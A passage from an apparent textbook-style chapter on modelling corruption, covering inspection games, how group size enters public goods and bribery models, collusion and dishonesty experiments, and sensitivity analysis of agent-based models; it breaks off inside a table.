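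Lee and colleagues then give the harvesters free information about enforcers. Legal logging now wins from 95 of 100 starting points, and the cycles of trust disappear because harvesters save nothing by ceasing to check. But some of this improvement comes from the odd assumption that harvesters always recognise an honest enforcer, and take a corrupt one for honest unless they learn otherwise. The 95 comes from a version in which harvesters recognise a corrupt enforcer 34 per cent of the time. Legal logging does slightly better still when they hardly ever do, because would-be cheats then take nearly every enforcer for honest and stay away. This deterrence comes from the enforcers' reputation for honesty, deserved or not, rather than from exposing corruption.

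Exploration changes the outcome again. If enforcers switch at random between honest and corrupt, at a rate of 0.002 in each direction, their honest share drifts towards a half when nobody pays bribes, because nothing else then affects them. This is well above the threshold of one sixth, and every starting point now leads to legal logging, with about 45 per cent of enforcers honest. If enforcers switch from honest to corrupt six times as often as back, the honest share drifts towards one seventh, just below the threshold. Every starting point then leads to a population in which 86 per cent of harvesters refuse enforcement and log illegally.

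The deciding factor is therefore how readily corrupt enforcers try honesty, compared with how readily honest enforcers try corruption. With these payoffs, the first rate has to be at least about a fifth of the second. Lee and colleagues conclude that educating enforcers could be more effective than concentrating on loggers. The argument is sound within the model, but it depends on two rates that the modeller chooses freely and nobody has measured.

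Even when bistability disappears, a trapped society can take a long time to recover. If every enforcer is corrupt and nobody hires them, random switching at a rate of 0.002 takes about 100 units of the model's time to raise the honest share to one sixth. At a rate of 0.00002, it takes about 10,000 units. A population that recovers this slowly is effectively locked in, so modellers should report the recovery time along with the final state.

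### The inspection game and its paradox

The paradox of the inspection game, that a heavier penalty changes how often inspectors inspect but not how often citizens commit crimes, follows from four numbers. A crime brings a gain $g$ and, if an inspector looks, a penalty $p$ that exceeds the gain. Inspecting costs $k$ and brings a reward $r$ if there is a crime to find. If a share $x$ of citizens commit crimes and a share $y$ of inspectors inspect, then

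$$\text{average gain from crime}=g-yp, \qquad \text{average gain from inspecting}=xr-k.$$

In the mixed equilibrium both are zero, so the inspection rate is $g/p$ and the crime rate is $k/r$. With a gain of 4, a reward of 4 and an inspection cost of 1, the crime rate is 25 per cent. Raising the penalty from 10 to 40 cuts the inspection rate from 40 to 10 per cent but leaves the crime rate at 25 per cent. The heavier penalty deters people at first, but inspectors then find too few crimes to cover their costs. Some of them stop inspecting, and crime rises until the expected reward for inspecting covers its cost again.

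Adding learning does not by itself remove the paradox. Ishikawa and Fontanari let citizens and inspectors copy their peers with a probability proportional to the payoff gap. In very large populations, crime and inspection then rise and fall in a repeating cycle, and crime still averages 25 per cent over each cycle. Heavier penalties make the swings wider. When the penalty is very large, nearly everyone is a criminal at the peak and almost nobody is at the trough.

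In a finite population, the penalty starts to matter at the trough of the cycle, when only a handful of criminals may remain. Chance can then eliminate the last of them, and without exploration crime never returns. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, with each group initially split evenly between its two strategies. Crime died out almost every time when the penalty was very large, consistent with the common-sense view of deterrence. It also died out when the penalty was barely larger than the gain. Penalties in between carried the greatest risk that everyone would become a criminal.

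Light penalties eliminate crime in a different way. Inspection rates are high when penalties are light, so all inspectors tend to end up inspecting by chance. They then continue forever because they have no colleague to copy who does otherwise. Crime slowly dies out because even a light penalty exceeds the gain from it.

The success of heavy penalties owes a good deal to the copying rule. To turn payoff gaps into probabilities, the authors divide every gap by the largest one in the game, for citizens and inspectors alike. With the payoffs above, raising the penalty from 10 to 100 has these effects:

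| Who considers switching | Chance of copying, penalty 10 | Chance of copying, penalty 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Caught criminal who sees a law-abiding citizen | 100% | 100% |
| Law-abiding citizen who sees an uncaught criminal | 67% | 4% |
| Idle inspector who sees a rewarded one | 50% | 3% |
| Inspector who found nothing and sees an idle one | 17% | 1% |

Caught criminals still reform at once, while everyone else becomes slower to react. Ishikawa and Fontanari attribute the success of heavy penalties to the inspectors' slowness, which gives crime time to die out before they stop inspecting. But a higher fine gives real inspectors no reason to become slower at noticing wasted effort. Scaling the inspectors' payoff gaps separately would remove the slowdown.

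Under "copy if better", as long as the penalty exceeded the gain from crime, caught criminals would always copy law-abiding citizens, who would always copy uncaught criminals. Crime would spread whenever fewer than half of inspectors inspected, and inspection would spread whenever more than half of citizens were criminals. The balance point would therefore be 50 per cent crime instead of 25, and increasing the penalty would change neither crime nor inspection.

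Ishikawa and Fontanari find that penalties also lose their influence when inspectors are very few. The outcome then depends on whether crime starts above or below $k/r$, which is 25 per cent here. If it starts at 10 per cent, inspectors find little crime and soon all stop looking, so crime takes over. If it starts at 50 per cent, all of them soon inspect, and crime dies out. This happens because one citizen and one inspector reconsider their strategies at each step of the simulation. With 1,000 citizens and ten inspectors, each inspector therefore reconsiders 100 times as often as each citizen. The result does not suit models in which inspectors change more slowly than citizens, for example because they follow an annual plan.

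All of these endings also depend on players never trying new strategies. *Understanding Recurrent Crime as System-Immanent Collective Behavior* studies a related game on a grid and treats crime as recurrent. Crime would also return in Ishikawa and Fontanari's game if inspectors and citizens occasionally experimented. When every citizen obeys the law and every inspector inspects, an inspector who stops saves 1 per round, and other inspectors start to copy. With a penalty of 10, crime becomes profitable again once fewer than 40 per cent of inspectors are still inspecting.

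## Deciding what group size stands for

A public goods game with separate roles contains at least five numbers that an author might call the group size. In a town where builders need permits, they would be these:

| Quantity | In the town | What it affects in a model |
|---|---|---|
| People who share the pool | Residents who use the roads and schools | What a player gets back from a contributed point |
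| People under one enforcer | Builders who depend on one inspector | What the inspector can collect, and how much threat is left for each builder |
| Accomplices in one act | The builder, inspector and clerk behind one false certificate | The risk of a leak, and each accomplice's cut |
| People one can copy | Colleagues whose earnings an inspector hears about | How habits travel |
| Whole population | Every builder or inspector in the town | How much chance matters |

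These five quantities can change independently. If the town hires a second inspector, each inspector deals with half as many builders, but the same number of residents share the roads. A result about one quantity is therefore not evidence about the others.

### People who share the pool

When the group grows, a modeller can hold either the multiplier or the marginal per capita return (MPCR) constant, but not both. Starting from the four-player game with 20 points each, the two choices lead to very different games:

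| Held fixed | Players | Multiplier | MPCR | Cost to a player of paying in 20 | Gain to each if all pay in | Fewest contributors who come out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Multiplier | 8 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 16 | 12 | 6 |
| Multiplier | 40 | 1.6 | 0.04 | 19.2 | 12 | 26 |
| MPCR | 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| MPCR | 8 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 12 | 44 | 3 |
| MPCR | 40 | 16 | 0.4 | 12 | 300 | 3 |

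With a fixed multiplier, each player loses more by contributing as the group grows, but the gain from full cooperation stays the same. With a fixed MPCR, the loss from contributing stays at 12 points, while each player's gain from full cooperation rises from 12 to 300. The last column shows how many players must contribute for everyone to end up with more than their initial 20 points. In a group of 40, that number is 26 with a fixed multiplier and three with a fixed MPCR.

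A player who cares only about money keeps the 20 points in all six rows. Any effect of group size on real players must therefore come from something other than selfish calculation, so studying it requires experiments.

Whether to fix the multiplier or the MPCR depends on the good. A bonus fund that staff divide among themselves has a fixed multiplier, because every extra claimant takes a share. A flood wall has a nearly fixed MPCR, because it protects each house equally well however many are behind it. Roads and clinics are in between, because extra users take little away from the others until crowding sets in.

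In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson made the classic argument that large groups fail because each member gets so little from the collective good that hardly anyone will contribute to it. His argument concerns a small MPCR, and only indirectly the number of members. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, separated the two by testing groups of 4 and 10 at MPCRs of 0.30 and 0.75. Larger groups did worse when the MPCR fell as group size increased. At a constant MPCR, the difference between group sizes was not statistically significant, and it favoured the groups of 10.

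Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, tested larger groups, of 40 and 100 people, in 87 experiments with 1,908 students. Most of the experiments ran over several weeks. In these, students earned extra course credit instead of cash, and anyone who missed a round automatically contributed nothing. At an MPCR of 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than groups of 4 and 10. At 0.75, group size made no visible difference. In three cash-paid sessions with 40 players, contributions were at least as high as in the course-credit version, so the use of course credit does not explain the result.

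The size of the potential gain may explain this. At an MPCR of 0.30, full contribution would raise each player's earnings by 10 cents a round in a group of 4 and by $14.50 in a group of 100 (in the experiment's dollars). Isaac and colleagues also tested groups of 40 with an MPCR of only 0.03, and contributions did fall in those groups.

A replicator model by Miller and Andreoni predicts that groups with the same multiplier, such as 4 players with an MPCR of 0.75 and 10 players with an MPCR of 0.30, will follow identical paths. The data did not entirely fit that prediction.

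The same contrast appears in one-shot games. *Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014) reports an experiment with groups of 4 or 40 players, 10 cents each and an MPCR of 0.5, in which the larger group contributed more. In the N-person prisoner's dilemma, where the payoff from full cooperation does not grow with the group, larger groups cooperated less. The follow-up, *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect* (2015), argues that most real public goods match neither game, because the return grows quickly with the first contributions and then levels off. The experiment found a curvilinear effect of group size for such goods. This fits the other two results if increasing group size raises cooperation while the return is still growing and lowers it once the return has stopped growing.

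The most direct test of Olson's argument needs large groups and a tiny MPCR. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, in *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, linked four German laboratories so that up to 100 people could play at once, for cash, over ten rounds. Each treatment had eight groups. They contributed these shares of their money:

| Players | MPCR | Multiplier | First round | Last round | All rounds |
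|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 41.8% | 12.6% | 26.9% |
| 60 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 26.3% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 35.6% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 32.1% | 3.7% | 13.4% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 39.1% | 7.7% | 22.8% |

For a good with a fixed multiplier, the fair comparison is between the two rows where the multiplier is 2.0. There, groups of 100 contributed half as much as groups of 8, and less than a third as much by the last round. Weimann and colleagues conclude that the results clearly contradict Olson because groups of 100 with an MPCR of 0.04 contributed about as much as groups of 8 with an MPCR of 0.25, but those groups have different multipliers, 4 and 2. Olson was wrong to expect large groups to contribute almost nothing from the start, but he was right that larger groups contribute less, at least for goods that people have to divide.

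With the MPCR fixed, increasing the group from 60 to 100 players raised contributions by two or three percentage points. Doubling the MPCR from 0.02 to 0.04 raised them by about nine. To account for both effects, Weimann and colleagues propose the "MPCR distance", the gap between the actual MPCR and $1/n$, the lowest value at which the group gains anything. The distances in the table are 0.125, 0.003, 0.023, 0.010 and 0.030, and contributions across all rounds rank in the same order. They argue that people contribute more when the benefit of cooperating is easier to see. In a second series of experiments, the distance explained behaviour better than the alternatives they considered.

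Simulation results also depend on what the modeller holds fixed. In *Group-size dependent synergy in heterogeneous populations*, Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2022) mixed groups of different sizes in one population. Smaller groups did better when every group had the same multiplier, and larger groups did better when the multiplier rose with group size.

### People under one enforcer

For an enforcer who takes a share of the pool, the stake in honest contributions shrinks as the group grows. In the game with three citizens and a judge, the judge gets 0.4 points from each contributed point and a whole point from each point of bribe. If the multiplier stays at 1.6 and more citizens come under the same judge, the figures are as follows:

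| Citizens | Judge's share of one citizen's 20 points | One citizen's largest bribe | Judge's share if all contribute | Bribes if all pay 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 24 | 15 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 28 | 35 |
| 39 | 0.8 | 5 | 31.2 | 195 |

With up to five citizens, a selfish judge gains more from turning a free rider into a full contributor than from taking that person's bribe. With six or more, the bribe is worth more. The judge's total income from honesty can never exceed 32 points, however many citizens there are, while the income from bribes grows by 5 points with each additional citizen. A laboratory result from groups of four could therefore reverse in a district of forty, even if the judge's character were the same. If the MPCR stayed at 0.4 as the group grew, each full contribution would bring the judge 8 points, against 5 from a bribe, so the number of citizens would not affect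 the choice.

The last column assumes that everyone is willing to pay, which is doubtful. The judge has only 15 deduction points, each of which takes 3 points from a citizen. If all 39 citizens refuse to pay bribes and the judge spreads the deductions evenly, each citizen loses about 1.2 points, so nobody should pay 5 to avoid them. But if 38 citizens pay, the judge can use all 15 deduction points on the one who doesn't. That citizen could lose up to 45 points, so paying 5 looks better. The judge can collect the full 195 points only if each citizen expects the others to pay.

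A model that adds citizens without adding enforcement capacity also weakens enforcement. In the group with three citizens, the judge has to spend 5 points on each offender to make free riding unprofitable, so the budget covers all three. With 39 citizens and a multiplier of 1.6, a citizen gains 19.2 points by keeping the 20, so the judge has to spend 7 points on each offender and the budget covers only two. Free riding may spread in the larger group because of this weaker enforcement alone.

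### Accomplices in one act

Secrecy gets harder with numbers. If each of $k$ accomplices gives the scheme away with probability $p$, independently of the rest, the secret holds with probability

$$(1-p)^k.$$

At a risk of 5 per cent each, that is 0.90 for two people and 0.60 for ten. Whether a large ring is still worth joining depends on what happens to the money. Suppose that a leak costs every accomplice 20 and leaves them nothing. In one case they split a prize of 100, and in the other each new member brings in another 50:

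| Accomplices | Secret holds | Each expects, prize of 100 in all | Each expects, prize of 50 per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 11.0 | 34.2 |
| 10 | 0.60 | −2.0 | 21.9 |
| 20 | 0.36 | −11.0 | 5.1 |

The ring of ten loses money when it has to share one inflated contract but does well when each member adds a contract. As with the public pool, group size alone does not determine the outcome.

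The result depends heavily on the assumption that the members' risks are independent. If the whole 5 per cent risk came from one audit that would expose the ring at any size, the secret would hold with probability 0.95 for two people and for ten. Ties among the members can also change the risk. *Understanding the enemy* (2025), a working paper based on more than 15 years of research in various countries, describes corruption as the product of resilient informal networks rather than isolated acts. If loyalty or kinship cuts each member's risk from 5 per cent to 1, ten relatives are about as likely to keep a secret as two strangers.

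The few available counts fit the idea that secrecy limits the size of rings. Corruption Watch's *Network science may predict political corruption scandals* reports that Brazilian scandals often involved about eight people, and that only 17 per cent involved more than ten. *Bipartite structure and dynamics of political corruption networks* (2026) also suggests that secrecy and the difficulty of coordination constrain large scandals. These records include only exposed rings. If each member independently has a 5 per cent chance of giving the ring away, a ring of ten is about four times as likely to be exposed as a pair, so undetected rings are probably smaller.

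The formula also leaves out everyone who sees the act without taking part. Ferrali's model focuses on these witnesses. It treats an organisation as a network in which any set of connected members can form a corrupt coalition. Corruption then arises in enclaves, which are coalitions whose members together are exposed to as few witnesses as possible. Better monitoring leads to larger coalitions, because a coalition can deal with a witness by recruiting him.

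Suppose two officials plan a fraud that three colleagues will notice. Each accomplice leaks with probability 0.05, and each outside witness reports with probability 0.20. If the two keep the money to themselves, the fraud stays secret with probability $0.95^2 \times 0.8^3 = 0.46$. If they bring in all three colleagues, it stays secret with probability $0.95^5 = 0.77$. But if witnesses report with probability only 0.03, leaving them out gives 0.82, so the pair is safer alone and also has fewer people to pay. A monitoring reform may therefore leave fewer rings with more people in each, so finding bigger rings afterwards is not a sign that the reform failed. Ferrali's simulations also suggest that hierarchical organisations are more corrupt than flat ones, so an organisation's structure matters as well as its size.

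Rings also overlap. *Corporate Cartels as a Criminal Network* (Thierry-Coudon, 2025) models firms that belong to several price-fixing cartels at once. Joining more cartels brings a firm more profit but makes each cartel less stable. Cartels are most stable when no firm belongs to more than one, but once repeat offenders connect them, denser connections make them more stable. The number of members in a single cartel does not capture these effects.

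### Cheating inside the ring

Accomplices can also fail because they cheat one another, and experiments on competing firms measure this. In a Cournot market, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Firms earn most if all of them hold back, but each is tempted to produce a little more. With a price that falls in a straight line and equal constant costs, a firm that breaks a perfect cartel of $k$ firms while the rest keep to it multiplies its profit by

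$$\frac{(k+1)^2}{4k}.$$

That is a gain of 12.5 per cent with two firms, 33 per cent with three, 56 per cent with four and 80 per cent with five.

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, ran such markets with two to five firms. Pairs colluded to some extent. Groups of three tended to produce the amount predicted when each firm selfishly chooses its best reply to the others, and groups of four or five were never collusive. Practice doesn't seem to make groups of four collude. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 periods, long enough for pairs to gradually become collusive, and none of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive.

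Later experiments mostly support this. The survey in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* cites one that found collusion increasing as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. Another found more collusion with two firms than with three, but the difference was not significant among the managers who took part. In both cases, the firms could not communicate. Bribe-takers in the same customs house can talk to each other, so collusion would probably fall less steeply from two people to four there than it did in these experiments.

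The number of firms is also a poor measure of the number of accomplices if some firms stay out. A cartel needs nearly the whole market because outsiders can undercut it, whereas a bribery ring needs only the people who must sign off or keep quiet.

### When company makes misconduct easier

Leaks and cheating make large rings fragile. But people may also do things together that they would not do alone, because each carries only part of the blame.

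Going from one person to two seems to increase dishonesty. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) had one player roll a die in private and report the number, then had a second player do the same. If the two reports matched, each player received that number of euros. Otherwise, neither received anything. Honest pairs would match in 16.7 per cent of rolls. The 20 pairs reported matches in 81.5 per cent, while people who played both parts alone reported them in 55 per cent. Half of the second players reported a match in all 20 of their rolls.

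Having a partner did not by itself increase lying. When the second player received €1 whatever the result, pairs reported matches in only 41.5 per cent of rolls, fewer than people playing alone. Pairs lied most when both players had an equal stake in the lie. Partners also took cues from each other. With equal stakes, five first players reported a six every time, and all five of their partners matched every report. Of the other 15 second players, five did so.

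The evidence doesn't show that three people lie more than two. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled data from 123 treatments and 10,923 participants. On a scale where 0 is honesty and 100 is the most profitable lie possible, groups of three scored 1.2 points higher than groups of two, after adjustment for other features of the experiments. The standard error was 9.5 points, so the data are compatible with a true difference of nearly 20 points in either direction. The meta-analysis provides no evidence about groups of ten. It also excluded experiments that punished lying, which removed the risk of a leak, the main reason to expect large rings to fail.

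Leib and colleagues list reasons why larger groups could lie either more or less than smaller ones. In a larger group, a lie benefits more people and each liar carries a smaller share of the responsibility, but more people also know about each person's lie.

Several experiments support the idea of shared responsibility. Behnk, Hao and Reuben (2017), in *Partners in Crime*, found that two people who send a message together are willing to behave more antisocially than one person acting alone. Verbel (2024), in *Easier Together*, compared bribery, which takes two people, with embezzlement, which takes one, in games with equivalent outcomes. Participants chose bribery more readily, which Verbel attributes to the shared decision.

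The most practically important result concerns the four-eyes principle, which requires two officials rather than one to handle a decision. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) found that the rule increased corrupt behaviour. If officials decided independently, it should reduce corruption. For example, if 30 per cent of officials would take a bribe and both members of a pair had to agree, only 9 per cent of pairs would take it. The rule can backfire only if officials influence each other, so a model that draws each official's honesty separately cannot reproduce this result.

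Falk, Neuber and Szech study a related mechanism, in which groups encourage moral transgression by weakening people's sense of being pivotal, that is, of deciding the outcome by their own choice. Suppose that a harmful deal goes through if at least one member of a committee agrees to it, and that each of the other members agrees with probability 0.3. A member's own agreement then decides the outcome 70 per cent of the time in a committee of two, but only 8 per cent of the time ($0.7^7$) in a committee of eight. In the larger committee, the excuse that the deal would have happened anyway is nearly true.

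Shared blame and leaks can operate together. Suppose that an accomplice gains 10 if the secret holds and loses 20 if it doesn't, that each leaks with probability 0.05, and that the act carries a moral cost of 12, which the accomplices divide among themselves. Each then expects

$$10(0.95)^k-20\,(1-0.95^k)-\frac{12}{k}.$$

A lone offender expects −3.5 and stays honest. The expected value is 1.1 for a ring of two, 1.7 for three and −3.2 for ten, and it is positive only for rings of two to six. A second person halves the blame and a tenth barely reduces it, while the risk of a leak keeps growing. The numbers are invented, but a rise followed by a fall would reconcile the experiments in which two people behave worse than one with the markets in which two firms can collude but four cannot. A straight line fitted to the effect of ring size could then slope either way, depending on the sizes in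 the data.

### People one can copy

In the procurement model, officials with more colleagues to copy were less corrupt. But having more colleagues to copy can just as easily spread corruption. If a tenth of officials are corrupt, an honest official with one colleague has a 10 per cent chance of having a corrupt colleague to copy. With 39 colleagues, the chance is 98 per cent.

The number of colleagues an official can see matters under some learning rules but not others. Suppose that 10 per cent of officials are corrupt, that the authorities catch half of them in each round, and that those who escape earn more than anyone else. An official who looks at one random colleague sees a successful offender 5 per cent of the time, however many colleagues there are. An official who copies the highest earner in sight copies a successful offender 5 per cent of the time with one colleague in sight, 37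 per cent with nine and 86 per cent with 39.

Honest and dishonest behaviour may spread less symmetrically in real offices than under either rule. In a later natural experiment, Ferrali found that dishonest behaviour spreads through an organisation and honest behaviour does not, probably because people share information about opportunities for collusion. If that holds generally, a wider circle of colleagues increases corruption, the reverse of the procurement result. A modeller can represent this by letting officials learn about bribery only from those who already practise it, but return to honesty on their own.

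On a grid, the neighbours a player can copy are often the same ones who share its pool, so one setting changes both groups. *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation in the spatial public goods game* (2011) examines the sizes of the groups in which players collect payoffs and look for strategies to copy. Very large groups sometimes increased cooperation by strengthening the advantage that contributors get from their position on the grid, so they did not behave like a population in which anyone can meet anyone.

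### The whole population

The number of people in the model matters even when pools stay small. Suppose that each round draws $n$ players at random from a population of $N$ and that players copy one another. When exploration is rare and payoffs affect copying only slightly, contributors outnumber free riders in the long run if

$$r>\frac{n(N-1)}{N-n},$$

a condition derived in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*. For pools of five, the multiplier has to exceed 5.02 in a population of 1,000, 5.21 in a population of 100, 9 in a population of 10 and 25 in a population of 6.

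The reason is that contributors cannot be their own partners. In a population of ten with five contributors, a free rider's four partners include 2.22 contributors on average, and a contributor's include 1.78. The free rider benefits from an extra 0.44 contributions, which offsets almost half of what the contributor's own payment adds to the pool. This difference disappears in a large population. If everyone plays in a single pool, $n$ equals $N$ and no multiplier is high enough. Fermi copying can then never raise contributors above half of the population.

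The formula also shows why a study that enlarges pools and population together should say so. In a population of 100, pools of 5 need a multiplier of 5.21 and pools of 40 need 66. Part of that increase comes from the larger pool and part from the pool's larger share of the population. In a population of a million, pools of 40 would need a multiplier barely above 40.

Population size also determines how often someone tries a new strategy. If each official does so with probability 0.001 per round, this happens on average once every 100 rounds among ten officials and once every round among 1,000. Corruption can therefore stay extinct for a long time in the small population but rarely does in the large one. Once a corrupt official has appeared, however, chance is more likely to spread corruption in the small population, as in the umpire game, where honesty was more common when there were more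 umpires.

### Reading a claim about group size

To judge a statement such as "larger groups are less corrupt", work through the model or experiment behind it in this order:

1. Find the line in the payoffs, the learning rule or the instructions where the number enters. A number that divides the pool is a number of sharers, and one that determines whose earnings a player can see is a number of people to copy. If the number enters in two places, the claim is about both at once.
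2. List what stayed fixed as the number changed, and what had to change with it. For a pool, this means the multiplier or the MPCR. For an enforcer it is the budget for punishment, and for a ring it is the total prize or the prize per member.
3. Repeat the calculation with the other quantity fixed. If the direction reverses, the claim is about the fixed quantity as much as about size.
4. Check the range. A comparison of two people with three cannot support a statement about departments, and an effect that rises and then falls will look different in each part of the range.
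5. Ask which of the five numbers the real case would change, and whether it would change only that one.

Suppose a ministry wants to merge two licensing offices, each with 20 clerks and one auditor, into one office of 40 clerks, and cites the procurement model in support. In that model, the number of colleagues an official could copy varied, while the payoffs and the population stayed fixed. The merger would give each clerk more colleagues to copy, but it would also double the number of possible accomplices and witnesses. If the ministry kept only one auditor, that auditor would have twice as many clerks to watch and twice as many to take money from. The number of citizens who pay for the fraud would stay the same. The procurement result covers only the effect of having more colleagues to copy, so the ministry would need a separate argument for each of the other changes.

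## Testing how far the result depends on the parameters

Valverde and colleagues varied the group size, the salary dispersion and one of the eight numbers in the procurement model's payoff table, the control probability. They kept the other seven fixed. Anyone who wants to act on their results needs to know whether the conclusions would still hold with a smaller fine or a larger bribe. Modellers can check this with a sensitivity analysis, in which they change the inputs and record how the output changes.

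Many modellers skip sensitivity analysis. Borgonovo, Pangallo and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis of agent-based models*, cite a survey of two modelling journals for 2009 and 2010 in which 76 to 88 per cent of papers had no serious sensitivity analysis. It helps to start with the steps that take the least work, because a page of algebra can make thousands of simulation runs unnecessary.

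### List what could have been different

Borgonovo and colleagues separate a model's parameters, which are numbers, from its procedures, which are rules such as how agents learn. The list should include both. In the procurement model, the procedures include copying any neighbour who earned more and updating all agents at once. The list should also include numbers that are easy to overlook because they have no symbol, such as the share of agents who start out corrupt, which is one half. Each entry needs a plausible range and a reason for that range.

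Some entries then become unnecessary. Multiplying every payoff by ten changes nobody's best reply, so we can set the contract value to 1, and only the ratios between the amounts matter. The published fine equals the surcharge, and a ratio of exactly 1 often means that the model is at the boundary between two kinds of behaviour.

### Find the thresholds by algebra

The procurement game has four situations in which someone may be tempted, each with its own threshold. These thresholds and the procurement calculations that follow are new arithmetic on the published payoff table, assuming every official earns the average salary. Valverde and colleagues did not publish them. As before, $\omega$ is the salary, $b$ the bribe, $\gamma$ the surcharge, $\delta$ the corrupt official's share of it, $f$ the fine, $\theta$ the honest official's share of the fine and $c$ the control probability.

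| Who is tempted | Corruption pays if $c$ is below | At the published values |
|---|---|---|
| Official facing honest contractors | $b/(\omega+b)$ | 0.167 |
| Official facing overcharging contractors | $(\delta\gamma-\theta f)/(\omega+\delta\gamma)$ | 0.018 |
| Contractor facing honest officials | $1-f/\gamma$ | 0 |
| Contractor facing corrupt officials | $1-\delta+b/\gamma$ | 1.9, so always |

The third row shows that, as suspected, the threshold is exactly zero at the published values and any fine below the surcharge makes it positive.

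Algebra can also reduce a long list of parameters to one quantity. Kolokoltsov and Malafeyev (2015), in *Mean field game model of corruption*, describe officials who are honest, corrupt or, after being caught, stuck in a low-paid job until someone rehires them. The model has nine parameters. Whether corruption pays depends on a single comparison, between the rate of detection and

$$\frac{\text{illegal income per period}}{\text{fine}+\text{wages lost before rehiring}}.$$

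Suppose that the illegal income is 1 per period, the fine is 1 and a caught official loses 2 in wages. Corruption then pays if the detection rate is below one third. If inspectors contribute 0.1 to that rate and honest colleagues add 0.5 times their share of the workforce, corruption pays only while fewer than 47 per cent of officials are honest. Doubling the fine lowers that threshold to 30 per cent. Two of the nine parameters, the speed at which officials change their conduct and the influence of corrupt colleagues, do not affect the threshold, but they do affect how many officials end up corrupt. Because honest colleagues make detection more likely, the model can have two stable outcomes, and Kolokoltsov and Malafeyev point out that the same policy may then lead to either.

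### Change one number at a time

Ten Broeke, van Voorn and Ligtenberg (2016), in *Which Sensitivity Analysis Method Should I Use for My Agent-Based Model?*, tried several sensitivity analysis methods on a model of agents who harvest a renewable resource. None gave a complete picture, and they recommend starting by varying one parameter at a time because this best reveals the model's mechanisms.

The table does this for the procurement game at a control probability of 0.1. The last column gives the control probability above which everyone is honest in equilibrium.

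| Change | Corrupt contractors | Corrupt officials | All corrupt agents | Control that ends corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 5% | 27% | 0.167 |
| Fine 0.05 instead of 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Fine 0.2 | 48% | 38% | 43% | 0.167 |
| Bribe 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 76% | 3% | 40% | 0.286 |
| Official's share of the fine 0.1 instead of 0.01 | 44% | 5% | 25% | 0.167 |
| Official's share of the surcharge 0.5 instead of 0.1 | 87% | 7% | 47% | 0.167 |
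| Average salary 1 instead of 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.091 |

With a fine of 0.05, a contractor who meets only honest officials does better by overcharging whenever $c$ is below 0.5. Officials who face overcharging contractors do better by being honest once $c$ is above 0.019. So when $c$ is between 0.019 and 0.5, every official is honest and every contractor is corrupt. The mixed equilibrium of the published case disappears, and ending corruption takes three times as much control.

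Doubling the fine also makes matters worse, but for a different reason. A heavy fine keeps contractors honest unless they are quite likely to meet a corrupt official, and honest contractors are the ones worth extorting. The share of corrupt officials therefore rises to more than a third. At this control probability, a fine of about 0.09 minimises the total number of corrupt agents. The published fine of 0.1 is close to that value, but a fine just below 0.09 would lead all contractors to overcharge.

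Doubling the bribe raises the officials' upper threshold from 0.167 to 0.286. Raising their share of the fine from 0.01 to 0.1 hardly changes the figures in the table, but universal corruption is then no longer an equilibrium at any positive control probability, because an honest official collects 0.01 from an overcharging contractor, the same amount a corrupt one would. Testing this parameter only at $c=0.1$ would have made it seem unimportant.

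The number of values tested also matters. Abdallah and colleagues ran their model with two punishment severities, 0.7 and 7. Comparing them can show that severity affects the result, but not the point at which harsher punishment starts to do harm.

### Change several numbers at once

Parameters can also have effects together that neither has alone. At a control probability of 0.2, for example, everyone is honest under the published values. Tripling the surcharge to 0.3, with the fine kept equal to it, does not change this on its own, and neither does giving corrupt officials half of the surcharge instead of a tenth.

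Making both changes creates a second equilibrium, so the game becomes bistable. A corrupt official now gets 0.15 from an overcharging contractor, more than the bribe of 0.1 from an honest one. If everyone else is corrupt, an official expects 0.52 from corruption and 0.503 from honesty, and a contractor gains 0.19 by overcharging. If everyone else is honest, honesty is still the best reply for both. Changing one parameter at a time would not have revealed the second equilibrium.

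Trying every combination of parameter values soon becomes impractical. Seven parameters with five values each give 78,125 settings, before any repeats. Morris screening takes less computation and can be used as a first pass. The modeller starts from many random settings and changes one parameter at a time to see which parameters affect the result. *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (2026) describes it as a way to rank parameters before a more computationally demanding analysis.

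The costlier analysis is usually *variance-based global sensitivity analysis*. The modeller draws all the parameters at random from their ranges, runs the model for each draw and measures the variance of the output $Y$. For each parameter $x_i$, two numbers, called Sobol indices, then divide up this variance:

$$S_i=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)},\qquad T_i=1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \text{all parameters except }x_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}.$$

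The first-order index $S_i$ is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if one knew $x_i$. The total index $T_i$ also includes the effects $x_i$ has only in combination with other parameters. *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) notes that the first-order indices cannot add up to more than one. When they add up to much less, a large share of the variance comes from combinations of parameters.

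Two parameters with two values each are enough to see how this works. These are the shares of corrupt agents in the procurement game:

| | $c=0.1$ | $c=0.3$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine 0.05 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
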